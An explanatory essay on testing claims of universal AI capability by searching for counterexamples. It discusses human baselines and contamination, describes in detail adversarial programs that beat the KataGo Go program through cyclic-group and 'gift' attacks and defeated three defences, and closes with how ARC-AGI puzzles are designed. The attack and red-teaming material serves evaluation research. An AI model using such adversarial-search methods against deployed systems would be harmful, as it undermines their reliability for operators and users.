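# Counterexample search as a test of claims of universal AI capability

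## What a claim of universal capability says, and what would refute it

Companies and researchers sometimes say that an AI system can do any intellectual task a person can do, or that it has no weaknesses left. Both are universal capability claims, meaning claims that a system meets a stated standard on every task in a stated domain. One task on which the system falls short refutes such a claim, but no number of successes proves it. People who want to test one therefore look for a counterexample, which is a task in the domain on which the system, fairly tested, falls below the standard. Since 2019 they have run such searches on Go-playing programs, language models and driverless cars, and they have often disagreed about what the results mean.

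On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system as intelligent as a human being. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." No counterexample could refute the claim in that form, because it specifies no tasks and no standard for deciding whether a failure counts.

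### The four parts of the claim

A testable version reads:

> For every task t in domain D, under conditions C, system S reaches standard P.

In symbols, the claim is ∀t ∈ D: r(S, t, C) ≥ P(t), where r is the system's result on the task and P(t) is the result it has to reach. A critic refutes the claim by producing one t in D for which r(S, t, C) < P(t). The refutation holds only if D, P, C and S were fixed beforehand.

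The domain is the hardest of these to fix. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has guessed that 2026 or 2027 will bring a model able to do "everything a human can do," and to match a Nobel prizewinner in many subjects. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* quotes him and objects that nobody in AI has described what people do. Its own list, which includes hiring staff and planning a child's summer, has what it admits are "gaping holes." OpenAI's charter uses a narrower domain. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," a definition that Franzen (2026) tied to the Astra launch in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what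 counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and labour markets. Under the charter's definition, a task could therefore drop out of D because its market collapsed, even if no machine's abilities had changed.

Breadth of domain and height of standard vary independently. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A claim that raises the standard while quietly narrowing the domain can therefore sound bolder and yet be easier to meet.

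For claims about human-level ability, P comes from a human baseline, the measured performance of stated people on the same tasks. The baseline depends on which people are chosen, and the records often lack the detail needed to choose them. The human results for ReliabilityBench, a test of how dependable language models are, came from 189 residents of the US and the UK aged 19 to 78. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) found no individual-level information in that dataset, so nobody can divide the 189 people into reference groups or get a baseline from it for a claim such as "better than a university graduate".

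P also needs a rule about repeated tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule) of 544 elementary questions about texts and pictures, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When a model had to be right on every variant and every try, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the 92.4% score belonged to GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor of the September model. Whether the best models "can" answer simple questions depends on which of these rules P contains.

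The conditions C cover everything around the model: the wording of the request, the time allowed, the tools, and the harness, which is the software that controls the model's inputs, memory and access to tools during a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the document that accompanied that model, reports results as a curve over levels of reasoning effort (how much thinking the model does on a problem) rather than as a single score. A model that fails at low effort may still succeed at high effort. Any claim that a model is *unable* to do something therefore depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out its best performance. *GPT-5.6* also notes that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those published earlier, so S needs a date as well as a name.

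### One failure against any number of successes

If a system fails one task in D, the claim that it succeeds on every task in D is false. Success on one task, however, does not imply success on the next. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can establish. Popper argued that scientists cannot verify a universal theory but can try hard to falsify it. If the theory survives severe attempts, it gains what he called corroboration, a record of how it has fared in tests so far. He refused to treat corroboration as a probability that the theory is true.

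The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote around 1970, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, that software testing can likewise show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the structure of the program to prove it correct. Such a proof needs an exact specification of what the program should do. Nobody has one for "any intellectual task a person can do," and those tasks, unlike the multiplications, don't form a finite list.

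Popper saw that a determined defender can save any theory by adjusting it after the fact. Defenders of AI claims have predictable replies: the failed task was never part of the domain, people do no better on it, the tester used the wrong setting, or the company has since replaced the model. Any of these may be true, but a reply carries little weight unless it appeals to a D, P, C or S that the claimant fixed before seeing the failure.

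### Every task, most tasks, or the average

Few companies explicitly make the universal claim, and a single counterexample does not refute a weaker one. Suppose a domain has 1,000 equally important tasks, of which a system solves 990 and people on average solve 900. The system solves most tasks and outperforms people on average, but any one of its ten failures refutes the claim that it solves every task. A critic would need 500 failures to refute the claim that it solves most tasks, and each new failure lowers the system's average by only a tenth of a percentage point.

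The charter's definition uses the word "most." Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, interpreted Brockman's claim as stronger than that. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Finding such a task would refute the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but it would not show that Astra fails to meet the charter's definition. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans," which can mean smarter in every respect or smarter on the whole.

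OpenAI's evidence also doesn't establish a universal claim. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. This score saturates the benchmark, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to show differences between them or reveal their failures. Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it beats the baseline on most levels, but the other 4% are counterexamples to the claim that it does so on every level.

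A claim about "most" or "average" requires a choice of weights, unlike a claim about "every." For example, "most work" can be measured by hours, by wages or by number of occupations, and a system could pass on one measure and fail on another.

A single failure can still count against the weaker claims when it points to a whole class of failures. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* traces many misread clocks to one weakness. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels on the dial, but their accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short, as an hour hand's does. Speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges also have pointers, and a class of failures that large gives a critic at least the start of an argument against the claim that AI can do "most" tasks.

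### What makes a counterexample valid

A failed test never bears on the claim alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed in 1906 that a prediction follows from a theory together with a set of background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the bundle is false. For a failure to count against an AI system, the tester has to secure the rest of the bundle:

- the task lies in D;
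- the people in the baseline reach P on it;
- the answer key is right;
- the test conditions are fair and match C;
- the failure repeats.

Suppose someone claims that a model can answer any question about a picture that most adults can answer at a glance. A tester shows it a clock with the minute hand at 52 minutes and the hour hand just short of the 11. The model answers 11:52, but the correct time is 10:52.

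Misreading a clock is a realistic mistake for an AI model. In September 2025 Alek Safar tested 11 models and five people on ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 custom-made clocks. People read the clocks correctly 89.1% of the time and the best model 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the top model at 50.1%. By mid-September 2026 the best score was 66.7%, from GPT-5.6 Sol Max, against 90.7% for people, according to Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*. A misreading from 2025 is therefore poor evidence about a model from late 2026.

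The defender may say that clock reading is outside the domain. This objection fails against the claim as stated, since most adults read clocks at a glance, but it has some force if the claim is about "economically valuable work". As ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* sets out, models must also judge whether the clock shows a valid time, rotate hands by a given angle and convert between time zones. Those are reasonable tasks, but people don't do all of them at a glance.

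The human baseline of 89.1% means that Safar's participants missed about one clock in ten. If this dial was among those, the model's error is not evidence that it falls below human level. The overall average doesn't show how people did on this dial, and five readers can give only a rough estimate, because their success rate on one clock must be a multiple of 20%.

The answer key looks safe here, because 11:52 is an hour off. If the model had said 10:51, the result would depend on the tolerance, and because the median human error in Safar's test was three minutes, a strict key would fail people too. Questions about pictures leave plenty of room for such disputes. In Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), one question asks from which side of a painting a traveller entered. The key's answer is "the bottom edge," but GPT-6 Astra and two other models each answered "the lower-left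 side" on all three attempts. If the track meets the frame near the corner, both descriptions are defensible. The three models may share a blind spot, or the key may be too narrow.

The conditions, C, should include a picture as large and sharp as people would need, and the tester should say whether the model may zoom in. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific images, lets models run code and inspect images with tools. Models often went wrong even after long inspection, so tools do not prevent every failure. But sometimes the set-up matters most. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested whether image generators could draw three clocks showing set times. Twenty current models got all three right in 34% of images when the request gave the times in digits, and in 75% when it described the hands and included a drawn reference dial. Whether "cannot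 draw the time" is a fair summary of many of these models therefore depends on C.

The remaining possibility is that a failure happened by chance. Suppose a model reads any such dial correctly 97% of the time, with errors falling at random. A tester who shows it 10,000 dials once each will get about 300 misreadings. If the tester shows each dial three times, the expected number misread all three times is 0.27. So a single screenshot of a failure, picked from a very large number of tries, is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task, and three failures out of three are much stronger evidence. Popper likewise held that it takes a reproducible effect, not a stray event, to refute a scientific theory. But if a claim's P requires success every time, one genuine failure refutes it.

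### Sampling and hunting

Testers have two basic strategies, sampling and hunting. When they sample, they draw tasks from the domain by a rule that ignores how well the system is likely to do, then count successes. When they hunt, they choose tasks they expect the system to fail. Red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, is an example of hunting.

A good sample can be used to estimate how often the system succeeds across the domain, so it suits claims about "most" tasks or "average" performance. It is a poor test of a claim about "every" task because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one task in 10,000, a random sample of 500 tasks will contain no failures about 95% of the time.

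Sampling also goes wrong when the system has already seen the questions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a system's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and found 13.8% of its questions contaminated under a conservative rule. Changing the surface wording of questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 in law. Contaminated scores overstate ability and hide failures that a counterexample search is meant to find. The usual remedy is a held-out set of test items, which testers keep from developers so that nobody can train or tune a system on them. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the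 exam's 544 questions private.

Searching for counterexamples is the efficient way to refute a universal claim, but it gives almost no information about how often failures occur. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social-media posts about elementary AI errors, wrote new questions of the same kinds, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Choosing questions by the failures of chosen models is called adversarial filtering. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a stricter form, used to build the academic benchmark of the same name, which rejected any question that the leading models answered correctly. A score of 92.4% on questions filtered in such ways shows that a model fails on some questions, not that it would fail on 7.6% of everyday ones.

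How much a search can find depends on its budget (the people, time, money or computation used) and its coverage (the share of possible tasks or kinds of failure it has in effect examined). Google DeepMind has enlarged the search budget for its exam by inviting the public to contribute until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 worth of merchandise for people who submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Coverage is harder to increase, since a thousand contributors who all try counting puzzles examine only one kind of task.

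## The Go programs: a hidden weakness in superhuman play

Testers can also automate the search for counterexamples. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which normally plays far better than any professional. The universal claim would be that KataGo never loses through a blunder that a competent person would avoid, whatever legal moves its opponent makes. Few people had made so strong a claim, but the way KataGo learns gave some reason to expect it to hold.

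### Self-play, search and visits

In Go, two players put black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. An opponent who fills all of them captures the group.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network lists plausible moves and estimates who will win. The search follows those moves through successive replies and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move. More visits take more time and make its play stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

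The network learns by self-play, which KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo plays both sides of a game and searches at every move. Because the search improves on the network's first guesses, the games contain better moves than the network alone would have picked. Training adjusts the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the process repeats.

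Self-play is therefore already a kind of counterexample search. If one side finds a way to beat the current network, later training tends to correct the weakness. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But in practice the same network plays both sides, so the search covers only the kinds of positions KataGo reaches against itself.

### Training the adversary

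Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo so that it could no longer learn, then trained a new program, the adversary, by having it play the frozen copy repeatedly. The adversary started from a random network, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of learning to play like KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run the network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights.

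A random network loses almost every game to a strong one and learns little from the losses. The adversary's training therefore began against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search visits per move.

At first, this produced a trick with the rules. A Go player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead on the official count, and won 99.9% of games that way. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics chip, here an Nvidia V100), or 0.13% of KataGo's own training. A Go player could fairly object to this counterexample, because people take hopelessly surrounded stones off the board before counting. By that custom, the adversary's stray stones would not have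 cost KataGo its territory, but the computer rules that KataGo uses leave them on. The wins were valid under the stated conditions, but they showed little about skill at Go.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. They repeated the training against the patched KataGo, this time for 2,223 GPU-days. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo, using only 600 visits to KataGo's 4,096. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

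### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and starts to fill its liberties. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

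The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo beats professionals, the adversary's wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo, which falls below an amateur baseline in these positions. If the adversary were simply better at Go, its wins would not be a valid counterexample, because they would show only that KataGo is not the best possible program.

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but surprisingly high for a program that amateurs can beat. People did far better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, with no computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would let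 a professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the attack on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The weakness is consistent enough that *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises players to start taking liberties from the surrounding group even if the race looks lost, because the program will usually play away.

### Three defences and a fresh attack on each

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness and trained new adversaries to attack each defended program.

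Wu had already introduced one of these defences, training on hand-made positions, in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

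Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had a full year of this training. One run produced another cyclic attack. A second run, started from an early adversary that had not yet learned to make rings, produced what they call the gift attack. In this attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit, in a shape where KataGo would normally take one stone back. Go's superko rule forbids the recapture here because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary uses the delay to revive a dead group.

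In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained an older cyclic adversary for 293 more GPU-days. The resulting adversary builds a bigger, oblong ring, and it won 75% of games against the May network.

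For the next defence, the researchers ran the contest between attacker and defender themselves, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With 16 visits or more, each defender usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which trained against the last defender, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Two adversaries trained separately, without access to the intermediate defenders, also learned to exploit rings. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the nine-round defender.

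The third attempt changed the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this local processing caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But with twice that many visits, it still lost to a cyclic adversary 78% of the time. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a hybrid of the two designs sharply reduced the original adversary's success, but Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as still vulnerable.

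The table lists the main results from Tseng and colleagues, including Wang and colleagues' figures for the undefended network. The adversary always had 600 visits. Its share of computation includes training any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, June 2022 | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
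| Undefended, June 2022 | original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
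| Nine rounds | ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | separate cyclic ("atari") | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | separate cyclic ("atari") | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | separate cyclic ("stalling") | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14% of KataGo's training compute instead of 10%, because they used a lower estimate of that compute. The 467% figure is so high because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, far less than the adversary had already received. The additional training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's own. This is weaker evidence than the other rows that an attack needs little compute, but it does show that changing the architecture did not remove the weakness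 to rings.

### Why the class survived

Each defence worked against the attacks it was trained on. People see a single idea behind all the cyclic attacks, and a player who can answer one can answer nearly all of them. KataGo's training did not produce that general concept. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on defences, Wu listed how these positions differ. The ring may be large or small, it may or may not enclose a protected empty space (an eye), the group inside may be dead or alive, and the number of liberties may vary for every group involved. Ten such yes-or-no features would give 1,024 types of position. An adversary that finds one type that works has little reason to look for the others, so a patch against that adversary covers only a small part of the possible attacks.

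Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces them all the time. Rings are rare, and what the network learns from other positions doesn't seem to carry over to them. Wu theorized that KataGo had learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a loop. The transformer result is evidence against convolution as the cause, but a shortage of examples remains plausible. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning does little to encourage exploration.

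The gift attack seems to have a similar origin. The shape is harmless in most games, and the superko rule almost never changes the right move. When Wu varied the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule is one of its inputs. But the mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a little extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes mistakes about rings.

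Finding attacks also took much more compute than defending against them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually make it possible to protect against the whole class. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents. Both ideas are reasonable, but they did not test either on KataGo.

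Their separate attacks on the nine-round defender show how misleading a failed search can be. After 1,401 GPU-days, the "atari" adversary (named after the Go term for a stone that can be captured on the next move) had stalled at a 4% win rate against the defender at 4,096 visits. A team with only that result might have judged the defender safe with enough search. But the ninth adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. It is unclear whether more training would have helped the atari adversary. The original adversary had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

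### What it costs to refute the claim

If every strong program has some weakness, the unqualified universal claim is false and of limited use for comparing programs. Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of robustness that allow finer distinctions.

Their term "human robustness" means that a program does not make blunders a person would avoid. In their definition, an all-seeing observer knows when the program is about to go wrong and may hand that move to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The definition includes the observer because it would be unfair to expect the person to predict the program's errors as well as correct them. It also requires a stated set of opponents. None of the defended programs was human-robust against opponents that a researcher can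 train at reasonable cost, since an amateur can answer these attacks virtually every time.

The next measure is the cost of training an attacker. For a system S and a level p, it is

> B_p(S) = the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats S in at least a share 1 − p of games,

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than S. This turns an unlimited claim into one with a search budget attached: nobody who spends less than B can make the system lose more than half its games. A successful attack proves that the true cost is no higher than what the attacker spent. A failed attack proves nothing about the minimum, because a better method might have succeeded for less. There is also a ceiling. A copy of S wins half its games against S, so at the 50% level the cost can never exceed that of training S again.

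By this measure, Wu's patches achieved less than one might hope. At 4,096 visits, the compute known to be enough to beat KataGo in most games rose from 2,223 GPU-days for the 2022 network to 3,671 for the May 2024 network. KataGo's training compute nearly doubled in the same period, so the attack compute fell slightly as a share of it. Both figures are for an attacker who starts from nothing. Someone who already had the older adversary needed only 293 GPU-days to beat the May network, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. Publishing a counterexample helps the developer patch the system, but it also reduces the compute needed for the next attack.

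Tseng and colleagues also measure how quickly a system's results improve when it gets more thinking time. They compare this with the same program's improvement against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. Giving the nine-round defender eight times as many visits cut the "atari" attack's win rate from 81% to 4%. Against the ninth adversary, sixteen times as many visits lowered the attacker's win rate only from 59% to 42%. How far a system can catch its own mistakes by thinking longer may therefore depend heavily on the weakness, and a claim that it can may be nearly false for some.

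### Positions that nobody plays

A sceptic can reply that these weaknesses have little to do with Go as people play it. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them before. A commenter under *Go has been un-solved* guessed that a simple liberty-counting rule, of the kind that fails on rings, would work in more than 99.9% of cases. On this view, the weaknesses are a curiosity, and KataGo remains superhuman in any sense that matters to a player.

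The objection succeeds if the domain is normal games between people trying to play well. KataGo's average strength is not in doubt. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported. KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the two stones were worth about 17 points, and after a heavy defeat in the first game Shin won the second by simplifying the opening and protecting that lead. Pelrine, a far weaker player, had beaten a KataGo bot while giving it nine stones. Both results are possible only if KataGo is extremely strong in general and very weak in one area.

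But if the claim covers all legal games, the rarity of rings in ordinary play does not defend it, because an opponent can make them deliberately. Once Pelrine knew what to aim for, he could cause the failure in nearly every game. A random sample of ordinary games would have missed the failure.

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial attack on KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026, so their robustness is unknown. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the formerly misjudged positions correctly because it has seen many more examples, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved." In summer 2026 the KataGo project released much stronger transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to assume that the new design removes the weakness by itself, though Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that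 a much deeper transformer would.

### How much carries over from Go

Go is unusually convenient for counterexample search. Its rules determine an exact winner, so a computer can score millions of games without dispute. No comparable rule determines whether a legal brief or a piece of advice is good enough. Wang and colleagues could also query KataGo's network as often as they liked, whereas a company can limit, charge for or block queries to its model. Such restrictions protect a model only partly, since Pelrine learned the attack from game records and other players used it on FineArt, whose code is closed.

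The adversary also trained against a single opponent that did not change. Many companies update their models often, and a weakness may disappear before an attacker learns to exploit it. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that change during an attack as a possible way forward.

In other respects, Go should favour the defender. KataGo is much further above human level than most AI systems are in their fields, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with playing safely. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings. I would not make the claim any stronger, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

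More limited evidence from other areas supports the same conclusion. *Position* (2025) describes a similar cycle in the wider study of attacks on neural networks, where each defence counters a specific attack and then fails against a new one. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tested driving and humanoid robots over eight generations of attack and defence. Some countermeasures partly restored performance, later attacks targeted the new defences, and some failures persisted to the end. Each platform had only one run, so the results can't show how often this would happen. The search also need not take as much computation as it did in Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a program plays badly and does so without training an adversary.

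## ARC-AGI: looking for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks. Its designers search by hand for tasks that ordinary people can do without training and that the best AI cannot. The search targets all AI systems at once, unlike the attack on KataGo, which was an automated search for one program's weakness. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series.

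### Two definitions of AGI

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave two definitions of AGI in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. Under the one he called observational, AGI arrives when people "can no longer come up with problems that humans can do" and AI cannot. As long as the foundation "or humanity in general" can find such a problem, AGI has not arrived. AGI in this sense is a universal claim about everything people can do, but the verdict depends on how hard people search for counterexamples. If nobody looked, nobody would find one, so the definition needs to specify an amount of search effort, which Kamradt did not do.

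His other definition is that a machine learns as efficiently as a human. It goes back to Chollet, who argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated scope of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge (its priors), its amount of practice (its experience) and how far the new tasks lie from the old ones. By this measure, if two systems have similar priors and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less experience on average is more intelligent.

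The two definitions can disagree in either direction. If a system could learn everything people do but needed a thousand times the practice, people searching for counterexamples would find none, yet it would be far less intelligent than a person by Chollet's measure. Another system might learn as fast as people on average but fail at something every child can do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that real systems with similar accuracy on the ARC puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

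Chollet also rejected the idea that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He wrote that people themselves are specialised. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper on the third generation, combines the two definitions by defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." The word "any" makes the claim universal. Because the standard is human efficiency, a system can fall short on a task it eventually completes.

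### The grid puzzles of 2019 and 2025

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 set, shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, and then one more input. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and draw the missing output, including its height and width. Chollet allowed three tries, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

In one of his examples, each input contains a red object and a blue object some distance apart, and in the output the red object has moved until it touches the blue one. If the gap in the first pair is three cells wide, the rules "move red three cells" and "move red until it touches blue" both fit that pair, but only the second fits pairs with a different gap. People find the second rule quickly because they expect objects to hold together, move as wholes and act on each other by contact.

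Psychologists call such expectations core knowledge and think people are born with them or acquire them very early. Chollet restricted the puzzles to four kinds of this knowledge: objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He excluded language and anything learned at school, so that neither people nor machines would gain from knowing more facts.

His evidence that people could do the puzzles was thin. Three people with high IQs tried them, and at least one of the three solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation announced on March 24, 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The foundation gathered stronger evidence for this set by testing more than 400 untrained people. The claim that humans can solve every puzzle still rested on the combined results of small groups. According to Kamradt, the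 average person scored 66%, while the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct one for every puzzle.

### Making the games

ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal.

The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it when it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. It checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, so they had to work out the same mechanics in their heads. Nine of the 13 who tried tu93 finished all nine levels.

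Each game starts as a written description, which the foundation's in-house studio reviews before a developer builds a prototype. The design rules again allow only core knowledge. They forbid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go." The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

A new game must also differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The studio's practical test of this compares the lengths of programs that solve the games. If L is the length of such a program, games A and B are probably too similar when

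> L(A and B together) ≤ ½ × [L(A) + L(B)].

This lenient threshold rules out near-duplicates but allows games that share most of their ideas. Suppose each game needs a program of 100 lines and the two programs have 60 lines in common. A joint program then takes 140 lines, well above the limit of 100, so the games count as different. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, a joint program can meet the limit only when the two games have practically the same solution.

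Next, automated players press keys at random. They must not beat any level within 50,000 steps, or any level after the tutorial within a million. The studio also maps the positions that a player can reach and calculates a random player's chance of winning, which should be no more than 1 in 10,000 per level. The chance is 1 in 355 in the tutorial of the game ls20, but the designers tolerate lucky wins in tutorials. Informed guessing had won a preview contest in summer 2025, where the top program learned to predict which actions would change the screen, tried those, and scored 12.58%.

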